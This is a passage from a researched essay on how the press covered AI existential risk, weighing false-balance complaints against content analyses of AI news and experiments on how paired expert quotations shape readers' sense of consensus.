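Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", later made the charge of false balance explicitly. Her Techdirt article *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) criticized a documentary that included both Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, and Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She argued that putting them side by side was not balance, and that viewers should have heard about the warners' more extreme proposals. Yudkowsky, for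 example, had written in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. That proposal shows how far some warners had moved from the modest research programme that Alexander described in 2015.

Weiss-Blatt's example showed that the film-makers had picked a warner with weak credentials, but not, as she wanted, that the warning lacked expert support. Yudkowsky has no scientific standing comparable to Li's, but by 2026 Bengio and Hinton were warning too, and the film-makers could have put either of them beside Li. Alexander had also complained about this kind of casting, but from the side of those who share the worry. When the press presents somebody outside the field as the warner, sceptics object that an amateur has a platform, and people who share the worry object that it now looks amateurish. These objections can both be valid for the same article.

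In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt also blamed mass media for making "AI doomerism" mainstream and asked journalists to explain who funds the people who warn. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted former billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried as the main funders of the movements behind the warnings. Readers should know this. By the same rule, an article in 2015 should have pointed out that LeCun's employer, Facebook, and Ng's, Baidu, had invested heavily in AI. Reporters named both employers, but as proof of expertise.

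In the Freethink article, Weiss-Blatt told journalists to "break the binary" between utopia and apocalypse because most possible futures lie somewhere between. This advice fits poorly with her charge of false balance. A critic who says a film gives one side too much weight has to sort experts into sides and know roughly how many are on each. If most experts hold views in between, sorting them into sides is a mistake, however much weight the film gives each side. Her criticism also concerns coverage after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which other researchers have read differently. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies in which industry, rather than its critics, dominated the news about AI.

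The economist Scott Sumner gave the best argument that no false balance was possible. Writing for Econlib in March 2017, after Vox had asked 17 experts about AI risk, he observed that journalists could compile long lists of very smart people who were worried and of very smart people who were not. He compared this to economics, where experts disagree about raising the minimum wage, and wrote that their division means nobody knows enough to say who is right. If AI is similar, a reporter who quotes both sides has accurately described a worrying situation. The calm of people who worked in AI did not reassure Sumner, because he would expect them to be calm "even if there were hidden dangers".

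One of Sumner's readers objected that his worried experts were Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom, none of whom had built AI systems. The reader compared them to the computer experts who had raised the alarm about the year-2000 bug while, by his account, the programmers who handled dates stayed calm. Sumner seems to have taken his list of experts from the coverage, so he could not use it to show that the coverage was fair. His argument also leaves open whether reporters misrepresented how opinion was divided. Without a consensus, they can't be accused of inventing doubt about an established fact, but a paired article makes a field divided 95 to 5 look the same as one divided 60 to 40.

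### Fifty-fifty, whatever the field thinks

A little arithmetic shows why each side could find the same format unfair. Suppose that a share *p* of AI researchers is worried enough to count as warners. An article with one quotation from each side shows a field split down the middle, whatever *p* is:

| Share of researchers who are worried (*p*) | Share the article shows | Error | Chance that two researchers picked at random disagree, 2*p*(1 − *p*) |
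|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | Concern overstated by 45 points | 9.5% |
| 20% | 50% | Concern overstated by 30 points | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | None | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | Concern understated by 30 points | 32% |

If a reporter picked two experts at random, the chance of getting one warner and one dismisser would never exceed one half. A reporter who nearly always quotes one of each must therefore be seeking them out. That isn't dishonest, but readers can't infer from the pair what share of experts are warners.

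Actual articles did not split their quotations 50:50. Hawking and Musk had 47 of the 113 words that the BBC quoted about the future of AI, or 42%. In the Fusion article, the warners' share was 11% if Hassabis counts as a warner and zero if he does not. The articles appeared within about three months of each other, and expert opinion cannot have changed that much in between, so the difference came from the reporters' choices.

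All this assumes that somebody can measure *p*, and the climate comparison fails on this point. Boykoff and Boykoff studied coverage of a factual question on which nearly all the relevant scientists agreed. A climate scientist who is 95% sure that people are responsible belongs to the consensus, but an AI researcher who is 95% sure that AI will *not* cause a catastrophe belongs to neither camp. This researcher sounds like Ng when saying that things will probably be fine, but may sound like Russell when asked whether a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction deserves attention.

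A charge of false balance can be tested only if the critic says how likely a researcher must think a catastrophe is to count as worried, because the result depends on that threshold. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If 10% is the threshold, an article that quoted one warner and one dismisser overstated concern by 12 percentage points. But the median answer was 5%, so at least half of the researchers gave 5% or more. If 5% is the threshold, the same article was fair or understated concern.

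Pairing misled readers mainly by leaving out the view between the two extremes. The typical researcher in the surveys thought catastrophe unlikely but possible, and neither a warner like Musk nor a dismisser like Zuckerberg could speak for that view. Reporters could have described it even without a consensus among researchers. In December 2014, for example, the BBC could have added one sentence saying that the most-cited AI authors who answered a recent survey put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8% on average.

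### Why reporters quote both sides

In *Special Interests and the Media*, the Brown University economist Shapiro (2014) built a mathematical model, with climate change in mind, of why reporters keep quoting both sides even when they know which is right. In the model, the truth is one of two possibilities, equally likely beforehand. The evidence is clear with probability *γ* and otherwise mixed. The reporter sees the evidence but readers do not. If the evidence goes against an interest group, the group can pay a cost *k* to produce a claim that readers cannot tell from a fact, perhaps by finding a credentialed expert willing to make it.

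Some reporters in the model are captured, meaning they always push their own side. Readers pay less for work by reporters they suspect of this. Captured reporters never quote both sides, so an ordinary reporter can prove independence by quoting both, and does so whenever two claims are available. The interest group knows this and supplies the second claim.

The reader then chooses a policy between 0 and 1, where each end is the correct policy if one of the two sides is right. The loss is the square of the distance from the correct end. After a report that quotes both sides, the best choice is ½, and the loss is (½)² = ¼ whichever side is right. If the reporter had passed on clear evidence, the loss would have been zero. The evidence is clear with probability *γ*, so the avoidable loss averages *γ*/4. Moving the policy from the interest group's worst outcome to the midpoint is worth half of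 the group's total stake *v*, so the group pays for the claim whenever the cost *k* is less than *v*/2. These results hold when captured reporters and reporters who always tell the whole truth are both rare.

Surprisingly, balance does the most harm where the science is best, because *γ*/4 grows with *γ*. Shapiro's example from outside climate reporting is the New York Times, which until 1979 routinely quoted the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette industry's lobby, on whether smoking causes cancer. Its editors can hardly have thought the science was still in doubt.

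The model describes one motive of AI reporters well. Shapiro notes that quoting a critic lets reporters print a claim they cannot verify without seeming to endorse it. The BBC did this with the line "But others are less gloomy". The model also supports Sumner. Shapiro treats divided experts as mixed evidence, and gives life on other planets as an example of a question that data are unlikely to settle. Superintelligence was similar in 2015. If *γ* is close to zero, so is *γ*/4, and a reporter who quotes both sides misleads hardly anyone.

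That reassuring result depends on there being only two possible truths, with mixed evidence leaving the reader at even odds. AI researchers were divided, but their median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. A reader who heard from one person on each side and settled on a 50% chance of catastrophe would have been at ten times that median.

Shapiro's model also fits the interest groups poorly. It requires somebody to pay for a claim that goes against the facts. Musk and Hawking seem to have believed what they said, and LeCun and Bengio were answering Sofge's questions. Weiss-Blatt would reply that rich donors paid to spread the warnings, and Shapiro does allow for groups that act from conviction, such as anti-vaccine campaigners. Facebook and Baidu had a commercial reason to prefer calm, but a motive to influence the news is not evidence that anyone manufactured an expert.

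Shapiro also found that the distortion disappears on apolitical subjects, where readers have little reason to suspect that a reporter is captured. AI risk had no obvious party line in 2014, yet reporters still paired their sources. Reporters' uncertainty and the entertainment value of controversy, which Shapiro thought insufficient to explain climate coverage, work better as explanations here. Climate reporters mostly knew what the science said. In a survey he cites, only 14% thought sceptics had important alternative views, though more than a third wanted to give them equal treatment. Reporters on AI had much better reason to be unsure. Shapiro also doubted that controversy makes a printed article more entertaining, but he was thinking of a line about sceptics beneath a headline on record temperatures. Some AI stories were about the quarrel itself, as when two billionaires insulted each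 other.

The articles in which researchers overruled celebrities need a different explanation, because their writers did not try to look neutral. Shapiro's model can still help us judge how far to trust them, since in it readers can more readily believe a one-sided report when it goes against the reporter's known leaning. Sofge admitted that he might be "too dead-set on countering the growing hysteria", and his article on Gates fit that leaning. His correction to the earlier Popular Science piece on the open letter went against it, which made the correction more believable.

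## How common were these habits in AI coverage as a whole?

Sofge, Alexander, LeCun and Tegmark all judged the press by articles they remembered or had picked out. Communication researchers use a more systematic method called content analysis, in which they sample articles and code each one for features such as topic, tone and sources. Several teams applied it to AI news from the years of the warnings. They describe coverage that was mostly about business and technology, more often hopeful than fearful, and only occasionally about catastrophe.

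### Thirty years of the New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) started with the more than three million articles the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. Three paid online workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed.

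Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. AI coverage grew steeply from late 2009, with more articles of both kinds. In thirty years of articles, the workers found only 231 mentions of people losing control of AI. But the share of AI articles expressing this fear was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was also among the newspaper's subject keywords most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015. Fast and Horvitz then trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control and ran it on Reddit posts, where that fear became more common over the same years.

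Reporters had contrasted Horvitz, the Microsoft research head, with Gates in January 2015, so he had a personal interest in whether the press was alarmist. He did not rate the paragraphs himself, and the study has more serious limits. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was even slightly above the midpoint, so a positive article about a robot vacuum cleaner offset a warning about human extinction. The list of fears also defined loss of control using the examples of Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a film about a humanoid robot that deceives people to escape. That category would have included both a paragraph explaining Russell's argument and one about a robot uprising, so the count can't show how often the newspaper confused them.

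### Mostly business news

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, looked at more newspapers over a shorter period. They searched the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times, USA Today and New York Post from January 2009 to September 2018 and found 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. They coded 399 of these, chosen at random in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. Each article had one main topic:

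| Main topic | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 143 | 36% |
| Science and technology | 96 | 24% |
| Politics and policy | 49 | 12% |
| Threats | 34 | 9% |
| Ethics | 25 | 6% |
| Science fiction | 15 | 4% |
| Education, entertainment and other | 37 | 9% |

About 53% of the articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48% at least one risk, most often the technology's shortcomings, job losses or privacy. The coders also scored how specifically each article discussed the risks it raised, and found that articles were fairly specific about misuse and unemployment but vague about threats to human existence and AI running out of control. This is the closest any of the counts comes to measuring the complaint about headlines, because a reader who learns that AI might end humanity, but not how, may well imagine robots.

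The sample has the fewest articles from the period when the complaints began. The yearly figures imply that it contained 10 articles from 2014 and 24 from 2015, compared with 265 from 2017 and 2018. It therefore provides almost no evidence about coverage during the winter of Hawking's BBC interview and the open letter.

British coverage was even more commercial. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed 760 articles that six mainstream British outlets published over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products ranged from running shoes to sex robots, according to Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Journalists often presented AI as the answer to problems such as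 cancer, and rarely asked whether it was the best answer.

Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles, a large share for one person, which helps explain why sceptics felt they could not avoid him. But some of those articles may have covered Tesla's work on self-driving cars without mentioning his warnings.

Tone depended heavily on the subject. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* includes a count of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, most of them British. Of these, 78 were positive and four were negative. An average over all AI news combines many articles like these with a much smaller number about losing control of AI.

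### Testing the "Terminator Syndrome"

In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested a complaint from some AI scientists and developers that negative coverage, and Terminator pictures in particular, had made the public afraid of AI. They called the resulting climate the "Terminator Syndrome" and worried that it would discourage scientists from talking to journalists and the public.

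One study used Google software to score the emotional tone of two sets of articles about AI and found no negative bias in either. One set came from the New York Times between 1956 and 2018, and the other from a broad range of outlets over three months in 2017 and 2018.

This is good evidence against the claim that the press was generally hostile to AI. It is not evidence against the narrower complaints, because the software analyzed only text, not pictures, and would also have missed false balance. The scores for a frightening quotation and a soothing one tend to cancel out, so the software could find no bias even if every article paired someone warning about AI with someone dismissing the risk.

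Tone is also a poor guide to whether an article is hopeful about AI. An article about a program that detects deadly tumours early may use many grim words even though the news is good. Fast and Horvitz used human readers partly because ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism about the future. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, add that sentiment analysis software is often a black box, which makes its scores hard to interpret. They also cite research that found the tone of AI coverage in established and specialist outlets gradually became more negative during the 2010s.

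Still, most researchers who used other methods agreed with Garvey and Maskal about the overall picture. In his article on AI hype for the Reuters Institute, its director, Rasmus Nielsen, cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He also reports that many computer scientists and technologists complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and dominated by killer robots. Nielsen co-wrote the British factsheet, so he was partly defending his own finding, but the review covered many other teams' work.

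### Which experts readers met

Readers of AI news heard from companies much more often than from scientists. Chuan and colleagues found that 64.7% of their American articles cited someone from business, 29.1% cited a scientist, and 23.6% cited experts from outside science, such as scholars of ethics. An article could count in more than one group. Scientists had been more prominent between 2009 and 2012, before AI became a large business story.

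In the British articles, a third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as came from universities and six times as many as came from government. Nielsen describes the one-third figure as a share of individual sources, whereas the Oxford Martin School announced it as a share of articles. Nielsen is probably right, because he helped produce the number.

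The Reuters Institute followed this up in 2019 with a factsheet by Brennen and three colleagues, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, on the AI scholars who appeared in American and British news over 30 years. According to a summary by Ryazanov and colleagues, the ten most cited scholars took up 70% of the media space in both countries. Women made up 6% of the experts, and the coverage favoured experts with industry affiliations over those who worked only at universities.

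Such concentration makes news coverage a poor sample of expert opinion. Suppose the ten scholars split their 70% of the space equally, at 7% each, and the other 30% was spread thinly over many people. The precision of a weighted average depends on the sum of the squared shares, which here is about 10 × 0.07² = 0.049, and 1 divided by 0.049 is about 20. A reader who remembered every quotation would therefore know no more about the field than a pollster who had asked 20 random researchers. If a fifth of the field was worried, a poll of 20 would typically be off by about nine percentage points. A less equal split among the ten would make the error larger.

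Reporters also had reasons to pick these ten. A scholar who has been in the news is easier to find and has already shown they can give short quotations, so the next reporter calls the same person. Ng and LeCun, for example, appeared in one article after another in early 2015. With so few people representing a whole field, the coverage also shifts when one of them changes their mind, as Bengio did.

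The preference for people with industry ties is harder to interpret, because those people disagreed about the risk. LeCun and Ng dismissed it, while Hassabis and Legg at DeepMind took it seriously. Without knowing what the quoted experts said, nobody can tell whether industry ties made the coverage too calm or too alarmed. Readers could easily miss that a professor introduced as an independent authority might also be on a company's payroll.

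### Risk stories within AI news

The complaints and the counts can both be true, because they concern different sets of articles. In the American sample, threats were the main topic of 8.5% of articles. If half of those articles had carried a Terminator picture and no others had, the picture would have appeared in about 4% of the sample. A coder working through a random sample of AI articles would call that rare, but someone who read only articles about AI risk would see the picture in half of them.

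Researchers who were worried about AI, or tired of answering questions about it, probably read many risk stories and remembered the irritating ones. Nielsen allows for this. He grants that articles with stills from the Terminator films exist, but says that industry led the coverage as a whole.

Obozintsev's 2018 thesis provides a small sign that the habits were concentrated in risk stories. Besides the experiment on students, it includes a content analysis of 64 stories from the New York Times, Washington Post, USA Today and CNN, published between 2007 and 2017, that had "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Two-thirds presented AI as social progress, and 21 presented it as a Pandora's box, a technology that could escape its makers' control, though a story could do both.

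Nine of the 64 stories named a fictional AI. They made up 24% of the Pandora's box stories (5 of 21) and 9% of the others (4 of 43). This difference is consistent with film references clustering in alarming articles, but moving two or three stories between the groups would erase it. The two coders also agreed so weakly on what counted as a Pandora's box story that Obozintsev thought chance might explain much of their agreement.

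The thesis also contains the only count of Terminator references from these years. The films came up just four times in the 64 stories, typically in articles about autonomous weapons. One New York Times article reported that people in the military spoke of "the Terminator conundrum" when they debated how much independence to give such weapons. The comparison is reasonable there, since the Terminator is an armed robot. But the count covers only references in the text, so it leaves out any story that carried a Terminator picture without naming the films.

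The best hint about pictures comes from Germany in 2024, when robots had become rare in press pictures of AI generally. *Robots and Code*, a case study of how German quality media illustrated the risks and dangers of AI between January and September that year, describes robots, androids and computer code as a recognisable trend in such articles. It used selected articles, so it can't provide a percentage. It does suggest that editors who rarely use robots to illustrate AI in general may still use them when the subject is danger.

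No published study appears to have counted Terminator pictures in the news of 2014–2019, or quotations pairing someone who warned about AI with someone who dismissed the warning. In a 2022 project description, *The robot or the brain?*, Lock called the evidence on robot and brain pictures anecdotal and noted that content analyses of AI images were lacking. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, still complained that researchers had mostly studied text. Hack (2023) looked for themes in how 200 media articles from a ten-year period represented and visualised AI, which is different from counting Terminator pictures.

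Researchers have studied paired quotations even less. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* comes closest, with a later sample of 40 articles from several European countries. About half of them included different perspectives "to some extent". That category would cover an article in which a doctor and a patient disagree about a diagnostic program, so the figure is weak evidence of how often articles paired someone warning about AI risk with someone dismissing it.

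Claims about how common these habits were therefore rest on recollection, such as LeCun's, and on examples that critics chose to illustrate their complaint. The BBC, Guardian and Popular Science articles show that prominent outlets paired people who warned about AI with people who dismissed the warnings, or set celebrities against engineers, but not that a typical article about AI risk did so.

One reason for the gap may be practical. If threats are the main topic of 8.5% of AI articles, a team that wants 200 such articles has to read about 2,350, nearly everything that Chuan and colleagues found in five newspapers over almost ten years. Searching for words such as "superintelligence" and "extinction" and coding only those articles would take less work. Horváthová (2025) used a similar approach in a London School of Economics dissertation on how British news media mix science fiction with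 discussion of AI as an existential risk. The dissertation is a close analysis of language rather than a count.

### After ChatGPT

Risk coverage grew later. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning, a weapon or a theft. Two people then coded 200 danger-related sentences from each period by hand.

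| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences in which AI was the source of the danger (each coder's figure) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | 15 (about 1.9%) | 100 (about 1.9%) |

Much of this new danger was fraud, cheating in exams and other abuses of chatbots, and most of it was not existential. But the share of danger-related sentences that were about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to nearly 30%. The vagueness that Chuan and colleagues had noticed in newspapers before 2019 had evidently persisted.

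The share of AI articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, the measure closest to the subject of the warnings, did not change. But the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100 because there was much more AI news, so someone who read the news in general would have come across the idea nearly seven times as often. The sample ended on 31 May 2023, so it included almost none of the coverage of the Statement on AI Risk, which appeared at the end of that month.

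*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten technology outlets, including Wired and The Verge, up to July 2024. Their tone was generally positive, but after 2022 they contained both more positive and more negative language, and regulation became a more prominent topic. General news may have been more negative. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a study of media worldwide in which most AI headlines were neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones.

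Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, more sentences reported somebody's statement and more mentioned executives, lawmakers and heads of government. They did not record who made each statement, but they thought the release of a commercial product had probably worsened the industry dominance that Brennen and Nielsen had described in 2018.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable but its outcome as open. Magalhães thought this served the interests of large technology companies, a complaint that neither those warning about AI nor those dismissing the warnings had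 made. He wanted journalists to give more space to people who had long called for radical resistance to how those companies develop and deploy AI.

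## Did these habits change what readers thought experts believed?

Counts of articles show what newspapers printed, but not what readers concluded from it. Coverage of AI risk could have changed how much readers feared AI, what they thought researchers believed, or both. A reader could finish the BBC's report on Hawking alarmed about AI but still think most experts were calm, or decide that the experts were worried without feeling alarmed.

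The charge of false balance is that coverage misleads readers about what experts believe. Researchers have usually tested it by measuring perceived consensus, which is how much readers think experts agree. The main experiments dealt with films, economics, vaccines and climate change, not AI risk.

### Film critics and economists

Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, ran the strictest of these tests, reported in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Koehler gave every participant an exact count of expert opinion. Participants could judge what experts believed from the count alone, so any effect the quotations had would be hard to justify.

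In the first three experiments, the experts were film critics. Koehler picked ten films from 2013 on the review site Metacritic, five that critics had largely agreed were good and five that they had been divided or lukewarm about. He removed the titles and names so that participants could not rely on their own opinions. For each film, participants saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative, and then estimated the site's overall score from 0 to 100. Some saw only the counts. Others also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew how Koehler had chosen them.

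People who read the opposed excerpts distinguished less between the good films and the mediocre ones. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The largest effect came from the experiment in which participants could not skip the excerpts, because they had to rate each one before estimating the film's score. Koehler thought that opposed quotations might therefore matter more in a real article, where they attract more attention than a background sentence about what most experts think.

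The effect was modest on the 100-point scale. In the first experiment, people who saw only the counts gave the good films an average of 90.0, and people who also read the excerpts gave them 88.4. The excerpts made the estimates significantly less accurate in only one of the three experiments.

Koehler also asked participants in the third experiment how far the critics had agreed with one another. Average perceived agreement was 2.53 among those who read opposed excerpts, 3.63 among those who saw only the counts, and 4.48 among those who read two moderate excerpts labelled as typical. All three groups had seen the same counts, so quotations could make the critics seem either more divided or more united. But one of Koehler's questions was whether the reviews of a film "often disagreed with one another". People who had just read ten pairs of clashing reviews may have been describing those pairs,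 so the large difference is weaker evidence that the quotations changed their view of the critics as a whole.

The fourth experiment came closer to the news. Koehler used statements that a panel of leading American economists had already judged, and recruited 402 people, of whom 393 gave complete answers. Each person saw one statement and the percentages of the panel that agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Koehler then asked how much the panel agreed, how likely two randomly chosen members were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The percentages imply a correct answer to the question about two members, found by squaring the three shares and adding them:

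| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two members share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Surge pricing for taxis benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason why American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

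The opposed comments considerably reduced perceived agreement on the carbon tax and surge pricing, where the economists agreed. They made little difference on automation and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided. This pattern was statistically significant for the general rating of agreement and for the question about two economists. It was not significant for the question about 20 further economists, which is the closest to an estimate of the share of experts who hold a view. Koehler therefore has stronger evidence that opposed quotations give readers an impression of disagreement than that they make readers misjudge how many experts are on each side.

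He also asked whether the economists agreed enough for governments to base policy on their view. People who had read the opposing comments were less likely to think so on the carbon tax and surge pricing. Average support for basing policy on the panel's view was 3.25 out of 5 when the economist who agreed with the statement came first, and 2.87 when the dissenter came first. The order of the comments had no reliable effect on the other answers.

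### Why two quotations can compete with a count

Koehler proposed four explanations, though he designed the experiments to find out whether the effect existed and not what caused it.

People may not take into account how a quotation was chosen. Koehler cites an older experiment in which participants saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalised from him to other guards, even when they knew the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty. Similarly, someone reading about the carbon tax may give the dissenter's comment too much weight even when they know that the dissenter speaks for 2% of the panel.

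Two opposed quotations may also lead people to sort all the experts into two groups. When people divide a question into two categories, their estimates for each tend towards half. Koehler suggested testing this by quoting experts in proportion to their numbers, which should reduce the distortion if he is right.

Another possibility is that conflict makes people feel unsure, so they give less extreme answers. In earlier research, people who heard both sides of a legal case were less confident in their predictions than people who heard one side, even when hearing both made the predictions more accurate.

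The last explanation is dilution, in which useless information weakens the effect of useful information. Readers may decide that the two comments cancel out, yet still be less influenced by the counts. Koehler thought dilution less likely than the other explanations because two typical film reviews, which also added little, had not blurred the difference between films in the same way. But he could not rule it out, because the results for people who read typical reviews fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

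### Vaccines and climate change

Experiments with news articles are more realistic than Koehler's tables, but they make it harder to tell which part of an article had the effect. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of article. Some read claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, some read only one side, and some read about something else. Those who read the balanced article were more likely to believe that experts were divided, and less certain that vaccines did not cause autism.

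Dixon and Clarke's analysis suggests that balance made readers less certain because it made them think the experts were divided. If so, people who are wrong about what experts believe can end up wrong about the danger too. But Dixon and Clarke inferred this order of events, since they controlled only which article people read, not what they believed about experts. Respectful Insolence's *Calling out false “balance” on vaccines and autism* (2013) describes a companion experiment with 320 students, in which those who read the balanced article were also much more likely to believe in the link themselves than those who read an article denying it.

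Readers' beliefs about what experts think can change much more than their own opinions. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. A short message about the scientific consensus reduced misperceptions of that consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised people's own belief in climate change only slightly. Polling people about their own fears is therefore a poor substitute for asking them what experts think.

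Corbett and Durfee (2004), in *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, are often cited as a mixed result. They gave 209 students at the University of Utah one of four versions of a news story reporting that part of the Antarctic ice sheet was getting thicker. One version added scientists who disputed the finding, another added context from the wider research, which had mostly found thinning, a third added both, and the fourth added neither. The students then rated how certain global warming was according to the story, on a scale from 1 to 6:

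| Version of the story | Average certainty |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 2.7 |
| Scientists who disagreed | 3.1 |
| Both additions | 3.7 |
| Context from other research | 4.1 |

Context raised readers' certainty, while the disagreeing scientists made no statistically significant difference. Corbett and Durfee wrote that controversy had reduced certainty, but certainty was lower only in comparison with the version that added context. The version with disagreement scored slightly higher than the plain story, probably because the plain story seemed to count against global warming, so scientists who disputed it were defending the consensus. The experiment therefore did not test the usual complaint that reporters add dissenters to stories about things most scientists accept. It is better evidence that one paragraph on the wider research can change how readers understand a surprising finding.

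In *When Fairness is Flawed*, Imundo (2021) and the psychologist David Rapp ran three experiments on climate change. People who read a contrarian view thought that experts agreed less, even when a mainstream view accompanied it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But people who then read a statement about where most experts stood showed no such drop, and some of their answers moved closer to the consensus. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) recommends that journalists who still want to quote fringe voices include such a statement, a practice Dunwoody called weight-of-evidence reporting.

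This result is compatible with Koehler's finding that opposed quotations had an effect even beside an exact count, because the experiments made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp measured how much a statement of consensus helps people who have read a contrarian, while Koehler measured how much opposed quotations distort the view of people who already have the numbers. A statement of consensus could help a great deal without removing the whole effect of the quotations, and its form may matter. Koehler cites an experiment on vaccines in which figures on expert opinion worked better beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

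### What carries over to AI

AI researchers had no overwhelming consensus about existential risk that reporters could have obscured. Field (2025) later surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and still found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome and 62% gave less. Two researchers picked at random would be on the same side of the 10% threshold 53% of the time (0.38² + 0.62²), barely above the 50% minimum for any question with two answers.

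By that measure, the danger of AI is much more like Koehler's minimum wage question than his carbon tax question. Scott Sumner had also compared AI risk to the minimum wage. Koehler's opposing comments did little harm on the minimum wage because economists really were divided on it. Likewise, readers who saw Musk's view beside Zuckerberg's and concluded that informed people disagreed about AI were right.

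Koehler's experiment gives more reason to worry about one-sided articles than about the pairings, though film reviews are very different from AI. Participants thought the critics agreed more after reading two similar reviews than after seeing the counts alone. Sofge's article on Gates quoted four sceptical researchers and no worried ones, so it could have made a divided field seem united.

Paired quotations could still have hidden what researchers agreed on. None of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and only 11% of those in the 2016 survey wanted AI safety research to have a lower priority. That is close to the level of agreement on Koehler's surge pricing statement. A quarrel between two billionaires could easily have led readers to think experts were split over whether the danger was imminent or whether safety research was worth doing.

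Some features of AI coverage could have made the effect stronger than it was in the laboratory. Koehler's participants saw exact counts of expert opinion, while readers of the BBC or the Guardian usually had none. Koehler also chose subjects on which few people have firm opinions, and in 2014 existential risk from AI was probably another such subject. If Imundo and Rapp's result applies, Hawking's lack of credentials in AI would not have led readers to discount his views.

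The experiments mainly measured how much readers thought experts agreed, which makes sense when the experts are answering a yes-or-no question. They missed what mattered most about opinion among AI researchers, which was how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was. A reader could correctly believe that the field was divided without realising that the median estimate was only 5%, and might imagine that half of researchers expected a catastrophe and half ruled it out. If Koehler is right that opposed quotations make people think in two categories, an article that paired them would encourage this mistake, but nobody has tested this.

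### Polls about the public's own fears

Nobody appears to have measured between 2014 and 2019 what readers thought AI experts believed about existential risk. The polls from those years asked people about their own views. In 2019, GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, published one of the most detailed surveys of the American public, which covered trust in the organisations that build AI, support for developing AI, and forecasts.

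On average, respondents gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence, GovAI's term for human-level machines, would exist within ten years. The public expected such machines decades sooner than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed in 2016, but this does not show that people misjudged what the researchers believed. Respondents may have known that experts expected a later date and disagreed with them, assumed that experts shared their view, or not thought about experts at all.

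The same respondents were not especially frightened of AI. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, they put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, level with synthetic biology and below the other 13 global risks listed. Natural disasters (69%) and cyber attacks (68%) ranked highest.

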